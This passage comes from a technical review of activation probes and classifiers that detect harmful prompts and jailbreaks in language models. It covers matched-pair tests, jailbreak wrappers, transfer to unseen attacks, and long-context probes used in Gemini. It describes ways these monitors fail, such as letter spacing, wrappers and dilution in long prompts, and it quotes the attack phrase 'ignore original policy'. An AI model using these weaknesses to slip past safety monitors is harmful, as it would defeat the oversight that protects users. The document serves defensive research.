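The harmful request scores one point higher in every pair. A threshold of 2.5 catches all three harmful requests but also flags two harmless ones. A threshold of 8.5 flags no harmless requests but misses two harmful ones, and a threshold of 5.5 makes one error of each kind. The ranking within pairs is perfect, but the AUROC is only 0.67 because it also compares requests across topics. For example, the harmless explosives request scores higher than the harmful requests about invoices and locks.

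The score in this example is the sum of a topic effect and a smaller harm effect. With some noise added, it becomes

s = T + δ·y + ε

where T is shared by both requests in a pair, y is 1 for the harmful request and 0 for the harmless one, δ is the effect of harm, and ε is noise that differs between the two. Subtracting one score from the other removes T. If T and ε are normally distributed with standard deviations τ and σ, then

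share of pairs ranked correctly = Φ(δ / (√2 · σ))

AUROC = Φ(δ / √(2(τ² + σ²)))

The lowest values in the study were an AUROC of 0.701 and 82.9% of pairs in the right order. With these values, τ² would be about 70% of τ² + σ². Under this statistical model, most of the variation in scores among requests with the same label comes from whatever the two requests in a pair share, which is probably mainly the topic but could include length and phrasing.

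Schwarz tested how much the exact match matters by randomly swapping harmless partners within each category. For Llama, the share of correctly ranked pairs fell from 82.9% to 71.2%. It also fell for the other models, though the drop for Qwen2.5-32B, from 92.9% to 88.0%, was of borderline statistical significance. Matched partners therefore have more in common than a broad category such as fraud.

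Schwarz cites Petrov (2026), who tried to remove refusals using the differences between matched prompts. In a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, the difference between paired prompts was about a tenth the size of the component they shared. Directions derived from these differences removed no refusals in the settings tested.

A new threshold helped, but not enough. Schwarz chose thresholds on four-fifths of the Twin-70 pairs and applied them to the rest, measuring

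balanced error = ½ × (share of harmful requests missed + share of harmless requests flagged)

When labelled pairs were used to set the threshold, the probes had a balanced error (the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates) of 0.229 to 0.329, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. With the unchanged threshold, the balanced error was at least 0.34 in every model. A misplaced threshold therefore caused much of the false-positive problem, but a large error remained after it was corrected.

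Schwarz calls the combination of good ranking on ordinary datasets and poor decisions on matched pairs an "entanglement wall" and defines statistical criteria for it. One criterion requires at least one of three serious failures at the unchanged threshold, even after allowing for sampling error: catching fewer than 90% of harmful requests, flagging more than 20% of harmless partners, or flagging more than 10% of XSTest's safe prompts. Three of the five models met all the criteria. The other two did not meet the criteria for the opposite pattern either, because those allow at most 20% of harmless partners to be flagged.

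### Other classifiers make the opposite error

The high false-positive rate depends on the type of probe. Schwarz trained three other classifiers on the same hidden states and the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, along with two text-only baselines. The table shows their results on Twin-70, with ranges over the five models:

| Classifier | AUROC | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners flagged |
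|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.701–0.860 | 82.9–92.9% | 94.3–100% | 68.6–98.6% |
| Logistic regression | 0.799–0.893 | 94.3–97.1% | 42.9–67.1% | 1.4–7.1% |
| Support vector machine | 0.726–0.803 | 90.0–97.1% | 20.0–57.1% | 1.4–21.4% |
| Small neural network | 0.778–0.876 | 91.4–97.1% | 28.6–52.9% | 0–5.7% |
| TF-IDF, words | 0.535 | 59.3% | 72.9% | 65.7% |
| TF-IDF, characters | 0.567 | 70.0% | 78.6% | 80.0% |

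The logistic probes flagged few of the matched harmless requests but missed from a third to more than half of the harmful ones. On AdvBench and Alpaca, all four types of hidden-state classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.996 and detected between 92% and 98% of new harmful requests. Those results did not indicate that one type would flag nearly every request in Twin-70 and another would miss many of the harmful ones.

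With refitted thresholds, the logistic probes had a balanced error of 0.164 in three models, 0.186 in Mistral-7B and 0.300 in Llama. They ranked requests better than the mean-difference probes did, but still had no threshold that worked well for all topics. The neural network and the support vector machine, which can both learn curved boundaries, did no better than logistic regression.

None of the three alternative classifiers flagged any of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. XSTest's prompts are short questions, whereas AdvBench consists of instructions, so the classifiers may have learned to give questions low scores rather than to disregard alarming words. They also missed many harmful prompts in Twin-70, which shows that a low false-positive rate on one set of hard negatives can come from a threshold that is too strict in general.

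The text-only baselines fell further than the hidden-state probes. TF-IDF classifiers had an AUROC of 0.976 with words and 0.987 with characters on AdvBench and Alpaca, but 0.535 and 0.567 on Twin-70, where the character version flagged 56 harmless requests and only 55 harmful ones. Wording alone was therefore enough to separate the original datasets almost perfectly, but what these classifiers learned from it barely helped when the topic was the same. The probes could still partly distinguish harmful requests from their harmless partners, so they had learned more than these word statistics.

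Schwarz also tested a sensor that reads hidden states while the model writes its answer, rather than while it processes the prompt, and compares them with stored examples of harmful and harmless requests. In the three smaller models, it caught at least 90% of the harmful Twin-70 requests but still flagged 46% to 74% of their harmless partners and 63% to 70% of XSTest's safe prompts.

### Training on matched pairs

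The errors shrank when Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs. The experiment used the three smaller models and the same three kinds of classifier, trained on four-fifths of Twin-70 and tested on the rest. Both requests in a pair were kept in the same set, so that a classifier could not recognise a test request from having seen its partner in training.

AUROC was between 0.980 and 0.995 on the held-out pairs. Without further training, the classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.972 to 0.982 on the set of 120 pairs and 0.930 to 0.973 on the set of 217 pairs. Training on about 112 matched requests therefore made the classifiers better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests on the same topic than training on 200 requests from AdvBench and Alpaca. The hidden states contained the information needed for this distinction, but the original probes did not rely on it because topic separated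 their training requests just as well.

The same information was available in the text. TF-IDF and MiniLM-embedding classifiers trained on matched labels had AUROCs of 0.865 to 0.955 across the four sets. Hidden-state classifiers scored higher on Twin-70, but in a separate test, adding an activation score to a text-based score changed the AUROC by −0.005 to −0.002, and the 95% interval included zero for all three models. Either the text-based score in that test was already close to the maximum, or the activation score was weaker than the best hidden-state classifier. Either way, the experiment does not show that hidden states have an advantage over text when both have suitable training data.

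Schwarz's definition of a harmless partner may explain why word counts did so well. Requests for moderation, prevention or authorised testing tend to contain words like "detect", "review" and "authorised", and a classifier trained on matched labels can learn them. These words are part of what makes a request legitimate, so a classifier that uses them isn't necessarily making a mistake. However, an attacker can easily add them to a harmful request, and the study doesn't test for that.

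Matched labels may not even be necessary. Schwarz also fitted a mean-difference probe to 3,008 hand-labelled requests in 43 categories of harmful and harmless content, none of them from the matched sets. This probe averages over tokens, reduces each vector to at most 150 principal components and corrects for variation within the classes, much as linear discriminant analysis does. It ranked every Twin-70 pair correctly in all three models. With a threshold from separate data in the same collection, it performed as follows:

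| Test set | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Twin-70 | 94.3–97.1% | 15.7–25.7% |
| 120 pairs | 83.3–88.3% | 5.8–13.3% |
| 217 pairs | 80.6–85.3% | 5.1–7.4% |

These decisions are much better than those of the original probe, which flagged 447 of 450 harmless partners in Llama. But the training data, the pooling and the correction for variation all changed at once, so it's unclear which change helped most. Schwarz also chose this method for the threshold test after seeing how well it ranked the matched pairs, so it might do worse on new pairs.

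An earlier version of *The Entanglement Wall* reported worse results for matched training. It used pairs selected in a different way, and classifiers trained on some of those pairs had an AUROC of 0.888 to 0.929 on held-out pairs. Their AUROC fell to between 0.661 and 0.780 when the test pairs came from a batch of generated text absent from training. At a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful requests in the pairs, the classifiers flagged 80% to 100% of XSTest's safe prompts. In the same batch test, the AUROC of TF-IDF fell from about 0.85 to between 0.56 and 0.60.

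Some of the apparent success in that version therefore came from traits specific to one batch of writing. The later results transfer better between sets, so they are less likely to depend on such traits, but they still could because all four sets follow the same definition of harmful and harmless. Pairs written by another team would be a stronger test.

### How far the result reaches

*The Entanglement Wall* is a single-author preprint by Schwarz, and no independent replication appears to have been published. Because the pairs contain sensitive instructions, Schwarz released the scores and code but not the text. Other researchers can recalculate the results from the scores, but they can't check the pairs for remaining differences in form.

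Twin-70 is also small, so its ranking results are imprecise. For Llama, the 95% interval for the share of correctly ranked pairs runs from 74.3% to 91.4%. The false-positive results are better supported, because the same failure occurred in the larger sets. In the set of 217 pairs, for example, the unchanged threshold flagged between 49.8% and 99.5% of the harmless partners.

The weights of two of the models, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, were edited to suppress refusals, but this probably matters little for the main result. Llorente-Saguer compared ordinary chat models with versions edited in this way and found that the AUROC for harmful requests differed by no more than 0.003, although those models had at most 1.3 billion parameters. In Schwarz's study, the unedited Mistral-7B also flagged 215 of the 217 harmless partners in the largest set.

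The choice of pooling could matter more. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer found that the harm directions from maximum pooling and from the last token were about 73° apart at the same layer. Each direction still separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.91 under the other's pooling rule. Since such different directions can both do well on ordinary datasets, Schwarz's error rates for maximum pooling may not apply to last-token probes.

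Llorente-Saguer also compared detectors without matched pairs. Across 12 small models, the mean-difference probe averaged 0.975 and a direction optimised for ranking averaged 0.982. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the mean-difference probe detected 70.6% of harmful requests and the optimised direction detected 79.7%.

Changing the spelling also weakened the probe. On 151 pairs, Schwarz asked Qwen2.5-32B which of two requests would be more harmful if fulfilled, and it answered correctly in 97.7% of presentations. With a space between all the letters, it still answered correctly in 98.3%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.732. In 135 pairs, the model judged correctly every time and the probe flagged the harmful request as originally spelled. Adding the spaces dropped 50 of those harmful requests below the probe's threshold. The spaces also pushed part of every request past the 64-token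 limit, so the lost text could explain some of the probe's decline.

The model's correct answers show that it can distinguish the harmful requests from the harmless ones in these pairs, even though the probe often fails to. But the harm signal may be less clear in an ordinary run, because asking the model the question changes its hidden states.

### Benign requests in jailbreak wrappers

Schwarz varied the harmfulness of requests while keeping the topic fixed. A test of jailbreak detection also needs benign requests in jailbreak wrappers, so that a detector cannot infer the label from the wrapper alone.

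*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a prompt-injection dataset in which 3,281 texts, about two thirds of the total, were made from five wrappers. Four wrappers contain attack phrases such as "ignore original policy" and appear only around malicious text, while the fifth is neutral and appears only around benign text. A rule that reads the opening words could therefore label all of these texts correctly without using the text inside the wrapper.

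*Before the Last Token* compares the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak template. Its last-token probes, trained on plain harmful requests, caught most new requests from the SorryBench collection but missed a substantial fraction of the same requests inside HarmBench's jailbreak templates. The misses are probably not due to unfamiliar requests, because the probes detected at least 96% of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench.

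The paper argues that a lower threshold would not solve this, since the probes already flagged some of XSTest's safe prompts. That is true of a single threshold for all prompts, but XSTest's prompts have no templates, so they don't show how a benign request would score when wrapped in one. A separate threshold for wrapped prompts could work if wrapped benign requests scored lower than wrapped harmful ones, just as a separate threshold for each topic would work in the three invented pairs.

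*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) introduces GoalFrameBench, the dataset closest to what is needed, which is built from existing jailbreak and benign prompts. Each prompt combines a goal, such as cheating in an online exam, with a framing, such as a scene in a film script. Some pairs of prompts have the same goal in different framings, and others have different goals in the same framing. Some goals are benign, so a role-play or fictional framing does not always come with a harmful request.

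Farzam and colleagues use these pairs to train a small network that splits a hidden state h into a goal vector g and a framing vector f. The training objective has three parts:

loss = contrastive loss + λ₁ × average of (g · f)² + λ₂ × average of ‖ĥ − h‖²

The first part of the loss, a contrastive loss, pulls the goal vectors (g) together when two prompts share a goal, and the framing vectors (f) together when they share a framing. The second part penalises g and f for pointing the same way. The third part rebuilds the hidden state from both vectors as ĥ and penalises any information lost.

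The detector then looks for unusual framing vectors. Farzam and colleagues report that this improves jailbreak detection in several model families, and that goal and framing are most visible at different layers. Because the detector relies on framing, it could flag a harmless request inside a suspicious role-play, which is an error if the label is meant to reflect whether the request itself is harmful.

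The two vectors also remain partly related by design. Not every goal fits every framing, and Farzam and colleagues argue that forcing the vectors to be completely independent would discard useful information. A detector may therefore infer something about the goal from the framing. Measuring the false-positive rate on harmless goals that use the same framings as the attacks would show how often this leads to errors.

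A stricter dataset would contain four versions of each request: harmful and harmless, each with and without the same wrapper. Suppose a probe gives these average scores:

| | Plain | In the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1 | 5 |
| Harmful request | 4 | 6 |

Making a plain request harmful raises the score by 3 points, but making a wrapped request harmful raises it by only 1. Adding the wrapper to a harmless request raises the score by 4. A threshold of 3 would therefore catch both harmful versions but wrongly flag the wrapped harmless one. A test with only the plain harmless and wrapped harmful versions would miss this problem, because it would show a 5-point gap and no errors. Adding a fifth version, with neutral text as long as the wrapper, would show how much of the 4-point increase comes from length. No published study appears to have tested a hidden-state probe on all five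 versions.

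## Transfer to unseen attacks and datasets

People keep inventing new jailbreaks, so a detector in use has to classify attacks that weren't in its training data. A random test split doesn't measure this, because examples of every attack end up in both the training and test sets. Researchers therefore hold out whole attack types or datasets. Their results range from near-perfect ranking to accuracy below 50%, but the studies differ in what they held out and how they scored the detectors.

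### Leaving one attack out

In a leave-one-attack-out test, the experimenter trains a probe on jailbreak prompts from all attack methods but one, tests it on the remaining method, and repeats this for each method. Because the probe never trains on the held-out attack, it can't rely on having memorised that attack's template, stock phrases or typical length. This is stricter than splitting by template, because a new template may still use an attack method the probe saw in training.

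Prompt length can still help detect an unseen attack if the attacks are similar in length. Suppose nine attacks average 400 tokens and the benign prompts average 20. A rule that flags anything over 100 tokens will catch a tenth attack of 300 tokens but miss one that consists of a short encoded string. If most attacks are long, a detector that measures only length will have a good average score.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a mean recall of 99.98% and no false positives when each of four attack families was left out of training in turn. These attacks try to extract an application's hidden instructions and are not jailbreaks. The benign prompts for training and testing came from the same pool, so the detector could have succeeded by recognising that pool. Holding out a benign source together with each attack family would remove this shortcut.

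The result also depends on how the experimenter defines a family. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) held out one jailbreak type at a time from a BERT classifier, which takes only the text as input. The more a type's strategy differed from the others, the less likely the classifier was to detect it. Several types belonged to one larger group, so when one of them was held out, closely related types remained in the training data. The amount of training data also varied, with the fewest examples left after removing character role-play, the most common type.

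Some attack families contain less variety than their size suggests. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompts in one released set of attacks shared a single harmful request and differed mainly in their final string of characters. A detector's recall on that set would largely measure its response to one request. The paper introduces a replacement set with 850 different requests.

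Hua and colleagues trained jailbreak detectors for models that accept images on two families of attacks and tested them on a third. Detectors that used the target model's hidden states outperformed classifiers that used embeddings from a separate model, FLAVA. Hua and colleagues conclude that detection requires the target model's own hidden states, but FLAVA is much smaller than the target model, so the difference in size could also explain the result.

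### Predicting jailbreak success

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, ran a leave-one-attack-out test on actual jailbreak prompts, with jailbreak success as the label. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and included each request unmodified, for a total of 10,800 attempts. Five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered the prompts, and HarmBench's automated judge classified each attempt as a success or failure.

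For each model, the team sampled equal numbers of successful and failed attempts and trained probes on the hidden state of the last prompt token, averaged over all layers. They compared a linear probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of eight units, and a small transformer. When the training and test data both included every attack type, accuracy was above 80% for three of the models and at least 70% for Gemma and Qwen.

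The team then held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. Mean accuracy fell well below those levels in most cases:

| Model | Linear | Neural network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 55% | 62% |
| Ministral-8B | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 51% | 48% |

Transfer depended heavily on the attack and the model. For the linear probe, 5 of the 11 scores in Ministral's average were above 80%, compared with none of Qwen's. The 11 scores apparently include one from a test with no attack held out, so the averages for unseen attacks alone are probably slightly lower.

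The success label removes several usual confounds. Both classes consist of harmful requests, nearly all in jailbreak form, so a probe can't score well by separating long jailbreaks from short benign instructions. The same 300 requests also appear under every attack, so no topic is tied to a single type of attack.

However, the attack method can still predict the label. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median attack succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%. If a dataset has 300 prompts from an attack that succeeds 40% of the time and 300 from one that succeeds 2% of the time, 120 of the 126 successes come from the stronger attack. A random sample of 126 failures would contain about 48 from the stronger attack and 78 from the weaker one. Predicting success for every prompt from the stronger attack and failure for the rest would then be right on about 198 of 252 prompts, or 79%, without using any information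 about the request.

A probe could identify the attack method from prompt length. Kirch and colleagues list formats that include a bare encoded string, a one-line request for a Wikipedia article, a role-play of several hundred words, and a set of worked examples repeated within the same prompt. A baseline given only the attack's name would show how much of the 80% accuracy comes from identifying the attack. The probe can't use this shortcut on an attack left out of training, which may explain much of the drop in accuracy.

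The drop is probably also due to a change in class balance. Half the attempts in the probes' training data succeeded, but each held-out set contains 300 prompts, apparently one per request, and so has the attack's natural success rate. On Llama-3.2-3B, that rate was at most 14%. Predicting failure for every prompt would therefore be at least 86% accurate on any held-out attack, but the three probes averaged between 55% and 64%. They must have predicted success far too often, as one would expect after training on balanced data.

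A different threshold could correct some of these errors, but accuracy alone doesn't show how many. Attacks on Ministral succeeded more often, with a median of 26% and a maximum above 90%, and its probes transferred best, which fits this explanation. Kirch and colleagues interpret the poor transfer as evidence that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, though they don't rule out shared features that their probes failed to capture. Their interpretation may be right, but AUROCs for each held-out attack would be better evidence.

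The probes had learned features that affect whether the models comply with harmful requests. Without intervention, the models complied with an average of 21.0% of 100 plain harmful requests. Using the neural network to shift hidden states towards predicted success raised average compliance to 41.0%, while shifting them towards predicted failure lowered it to 4.8%.

### From plain requests to wrapped ones

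In *Before the Last Token*, Doda tested whether probes transfer from plain harmful requests to the same requests inside HarmBench's jailbreak templates. The probes were trained only on plain harmful and benign prompts, and the threshold was 0.5 throughout. Their design follows SafeSwitch, a system that activates a refusal component when a last-token probe flags the prompt.

The last two columns of the table are estimates of AUROC against XSTest's safe prompts. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, a recall of r and a false-positive rate of f imply

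AUROC = Φ((Φ⁻¹(r) + Φ⁻¹(1 − f)) / √2)

| Model | Plain requests caught | Wrapped requests caught | XSTest safe prompts flagged | AUROC, plain | AUROC, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 0.92 | 0.69 |

On these estimates, the wrappers weakened the ranking as well as pushing scores below the threshold. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the wrapped requests would also flag 53% to 83% of XSTest's safe prompts. A larger probe didn't reliably help. The original probes first reduce each hidden state to 64 numbers. Increasing this to 1,024 raised recall on wrapped requests from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% for OLMo3.

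A last-token probe can miss a wrapped request because the final hidden state may lack information that is present at earlier tokens. The last token of a plain request comes directly after the harmful words, but in a wrapped prompt, role-play rules or formatting instructions may follow the request. The model uses the final hidden state to begin its answer, and that state may mostly reflect those instructions. Even if information about the request remains, it may lie in directions that the probe didn't learn from plain prompts.

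Doda's measurements fit the second possibility. The probe's output is unaffected by any change in the hidden state that is perpendicular to all 64 of its weight vectors. The direction from the average benign prompt to the average missed jailbreak had only 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length in the space those vectors span, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for the direction from benign to plain harmful prompts. A random direction would average about 1.6% in models whose hidden states have 4,096 components.

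Doda then applied the same probe to every token. Token matching located the original request in 35% to 55% of the missed jailbreaks. In all of these, the probe's score crossed the threshold on at least one token of the request. The highest score within the request averaged 0.946 to 0.998, depending on the model, compared with 0.121 to 0.174 at the final token.

This suggests taking the highest score over all tokens. Doing so flagged every wrapped request, but also every safe prompt in XSTest. For Llama, the highest score averaged 0.998 on those safe prompts, the same as on the harmful requests inside the missed jailbreaks. The high scores at earlier tokens are therefore weak evidence that the probe detected harm there.

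A likely reason pooling raises false positives on XSTest is that the early part of a harmless question can look harmful. At the word "kill", the model has not yet processed the "Python process" that follows. The probe also learned only from final tokens, so its scores at other positions may mean little. Pooling also gives a detector more chances to make a mistake. If 1% of harmless tokens independently crossed the threshold, a 20-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 18% of the time and a 500-token prompt 99% of the time. XSTest's prompts are single sentences, so the number of tokens can't be the main reason there.

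As an alternative, Doda used the order of the hidden states. One statistical model of sequences learned from plain harmful prompts and another from benign ones. Each new prompt of T tokens received the score

s = (1/T) × (log p(sequence | harmful) − log p(sequence | benign))

This method caught 97.0% to 98.1% of the wrapped requests and flagged 6.0% to 15.0% of XSTest's safe prompts. But every wrapped prompt was harmful, and the templates were unfamiliar to both sequence models, so the score could have been high because of the templates alone. Running the method on harmless requests in the same templates would test this. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

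### One harm direction across datasets and models

Llorente-Saguer reports much better transfer, but between collections of plain harmful requests. The tests cover four model families, each with a base version, a chat version and a version edited to suppress refusals. The resulting 12 models have 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions.

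The study's mean AUROC of 0.982 belongs to the direction optimised for ranking, not to the simple mean difference. To find the optimised direction, the method starts from the mean difference and adjusts w to increase

average of σ(w · (h₁ − h₀))

over all pairs of a harmful prompt h₁ and a benign prompt h₀. This is a smooth approximation of AUROC, since each term approaches 1 when the harmful prompt scores well above the benign one. The two directions were only about 9° apart on average. The optimised direction transferred as follows, with AUROCs averaged over the 12 models:

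| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, new prompts | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

XSTest prompts were easier to distinguish from harmful prompts than Alpaca prompts were, despite their alarming words, perhaps again because they are questions and the harmful prompts are mostly instructions. The Alpaca results in the left-hand column are better evidence of transfer, because Alpaca also consists of instructions. But JailbreakBench takes some of its requests from AdvBench, so it is not a fully independent test.

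Llorente-Saguer also applied the mean-difference direction from each base model to its chat version. In three of the four families, AUROC fell by at most 0.010. In Gemma-3, it fell from 0.979 to 0.922, but the share of harmful requests detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell much further, from 75.1% to 17.5%. The harm directions of the two Gemma versions were 73° apart, compared with 17° to 39° in the other families. A new direction fitted to the Gemma chat version worked well, which shows that the model still encoded the information in a form the base model's direction no longer matched.

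Even without such a change of model, the two kinds of probe missed an average of 20% to 30% of harmful requests at this false-positive rate. These figures somewhat understate the miss rate, because Llorente-Saguer set each threshold using the benign test prompts themselves. There were 750 of these prompts, so the seven or eight highest-scoring ones largely determined the threshold. For the base version of Qwen2.5, the 95% interval for the mean-difference probe's detection rate runs from 49.5% to 76.3%.

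These results come from maximum pooling over raw prompts. When Llorente-Saguer instead used the last token of the chat template in the four chat models, the optimised direction detected 90.8% of harmful requests at the same false-positive rate, up from 81.3%. Last-token reading worked better on plain requests, but it failed on many of Doda's wrapped ones.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Llorente-Saguer's AUROCs seem hard to reconcile with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose probes caught at most 43.4% of the harmful prompts from unseen datasets. Neither study used jailbreak wrappers in these tests, so wrappers can't explain the difference.

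Some of the drop in detection on new datasets could come from the threshold. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.98 means the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts are about 2.9 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them catches 93% of harmful prompts. If every prompt in a new dataset scored two standard deviations lower, the AUROC would still be 0.98, but the same threshold would catch only 29% of harmful prompts.

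But the false positives that Wang and colleagues found on Dolly suggest that the ranking got worse as well. The training data may explain why, since transfer should be easier when harmful prompts have the same form in both datasets. Llorente-Saguer trained on AdvBench's instructions and tested on other instructions, whereas one of Wang and colleagues' training sets consists of questions.

The choice of benign prompts can affect detection results as much as the choice of probe. In Llorente-Saguer's comparison with separate safety classifiers, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an AUROC of about 0.99 when the benign prompts came from Alpaca, but only 0.76 to 0.86, depending on the harmful dataset, when they came from XSTest. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 80% to 95% of harmful prompts with Alpaca and 15% to 31% with XSTest. Mean-difference probes also did much worse on Schwarz's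 matched pairs than on Alpaca.

Strong performance on these datasets doesn't require hidden states either. On the same plain requests, the text classifier WildGuard detected 99.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and Llama Guard 3 detected 93.2%. Both are fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, much larger than the models Llorente-Saguer probed.

Wrappers are a separate source of difficulty, and in Doda's test they lowered recall by 8 to 31 percentage points even though the requests and threshold stayed the same. Llorente-Saguer's results therefore don't show that a harm direction would work on jailbreak prompts, and Llorente-Saguer names adversarial prompts as the method's most likely weakness.

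Tehabsim and colleagues trained a logistic probe on 800 malicious and 800 benign prompts and evaluated it, along with three other detectors that use a model's internals, on 12 families of jailbreaks. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly. At that threshold, the probe on Llama-2 flagged 19.8% of the real user prompts in ToxicChat. MTK, which compares a prompt with stored benign and malicious examples at each layer, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them across four models.

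Choosing the threshold on real user prompts brought false-positive rates closer to the target but revealed that the detectors mostly missed some attack families, even some with a high AUROC. An average over families can hide this gap, since a detector that catches every attack in 11 families and none in the twelfth still averages 92%. Adding examples of one attack to a detector's stored data could also reduce its detection of other attacks, so extending the training set doesn't guarantee better overall coverage.

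### Recognising that an attack is new

A system could also try to recognise when incoming attacks differ from all the known ones. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test a stream of jailbreak prompts instead of judging each prompt separately. For each known attack method k, they measure how far a new prompt's hidden state x lies from that method's average and compute

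p(k) = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far away as x) / (1 + number of stored prompts)

A small p(k) means that x would be unusual for attack k. For each known attack, the detector averages −log p(k) over the last ten prompts, then takes the lowest of these averages. It raises an alarm if this value stays above a threshold for three consecutive prompts.

If the prompts come from a known attack, the average for that attack should be about 1. If the averages for two known attacks are 1.0 and 4.2, for example, the prompts fit the first attack well. If the averages are 3.1 and 4.4, the prompts fit neither attack and probably come from another source. Using the lowest average keeps a switch between known attacks from counting as new, except briefly while the last ten prompts include both.

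This detector identified 45.8% of unseen attack sources, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream identified 64.8%. After an alarm, the system sends all further prompts in the stream for closer review. Adding either version to an existing jailbreak detector intercepted another 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points of the attacks that had originally succeeded.

Length and templates are less of a problem when the goal is to detect new attacks, because an unfamiliar format can be a sign of one. But a known attack could also look new if its requests became much longer. Ordinary user prompts also lie outside every known attack source, so the method needs a stream that consists mainly of attacks. In mixed traffic, another detector would first have to separate out the attacks.

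## Probes in production and the problem of long inputs

Besides new attacks, users send much longer inputs than those in a probe's training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind handled this when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmful test prompts include both plain requests and jailbreak prompts. The work led to probes in public versions of Gemini.

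The probes read hidden states from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Length differs between training and use, since the attacks in the training data are under 10,000 tokens long and the long test prompts run to about 900,000. To make the long prompts, the team surrounded each request with code from software repositories, using harmful requests for one class and ordinary coding requests for the other. Both classes are long, so a probe cannot separate them by length, as it could if long jailbreaks were compared with short instructions.

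### Why pooling fails on long prompts

Mean pooling dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose a probe gives each of 20 harmful tokens a score of 4 and every other token −1, and flags a prompt if the average is above 0. In a 50-token prompt, the average is (20 × 4 − 30) / 50 = 1, so the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.9999, so the probe misses it. A lower threshold would not help, because a harmless prompt averages −1 and ordinary differences between documents would be far larger than this gap.

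Dilution can also defeat an attention probe like the one McKenzie and colleagues used. If each harmful token has 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 20 harmful tokens have over 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only about 6% in the long one. The long prompt's score is then about −0.7, so the probe misses it.

Taking the maximum over tokens preserves the harmful passage's score at any length, but the false-positive rate grows with the number of tokens. For a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens with independent scores, a 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold that each token has about a one in 90 million chance of exceeding. If harmless scores follow a standard normal distribution, that threshold is about 5.6. Twenty harmful tokens whose scores average 2, with the same spread, would typically have a maximum of about 3.9, so the probe would miss them.

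Averaging over short windows before taking the maximum reduces this problem. The average of ten independent scores varies about a third as much as a single score, so the threshold can fall to about 1.8, which the harmful passage would usually exceed.

### Error rates on short and long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested several probes based on maxima. Each one first passes the hidden state of every token through a small neural network, which produces a vector y(t). A design called MultiMax then computes

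score = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ · y(t))

where each vₕ is a learned direction, called a head. Different heads can pick out different tokens. The Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe, which the team selected for further experiments, instead computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one.

Another design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It generated about 2,500 probe designs, and two that the team examined were variants of MultiMax. The search compared designs using some long prompts, so its results are weaker evidence that probes transfer from short inputs to long ones.

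The table gives the error rates, with a prompted language model for comparison:

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
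| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Rolling means | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The results largely match the arithmetic above. The two probes that average over the whole prompt missed most long attacks, and most of the probes that take a maximum over individual tokens flagged many long benign prompts. The paper describes the attention probe as flagging too much on long inputs, but these results fit dilution better, because the probe flagged none of the long benign prompts and missed most of the attacks.

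Training the attention probe on long prompts also fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because their hidden states do not fit in the accelerators' memory. The rolling-means probe did nearly as well without long training data. The percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, so the difference between 1.3% and 3.0% would be only a few prompts.

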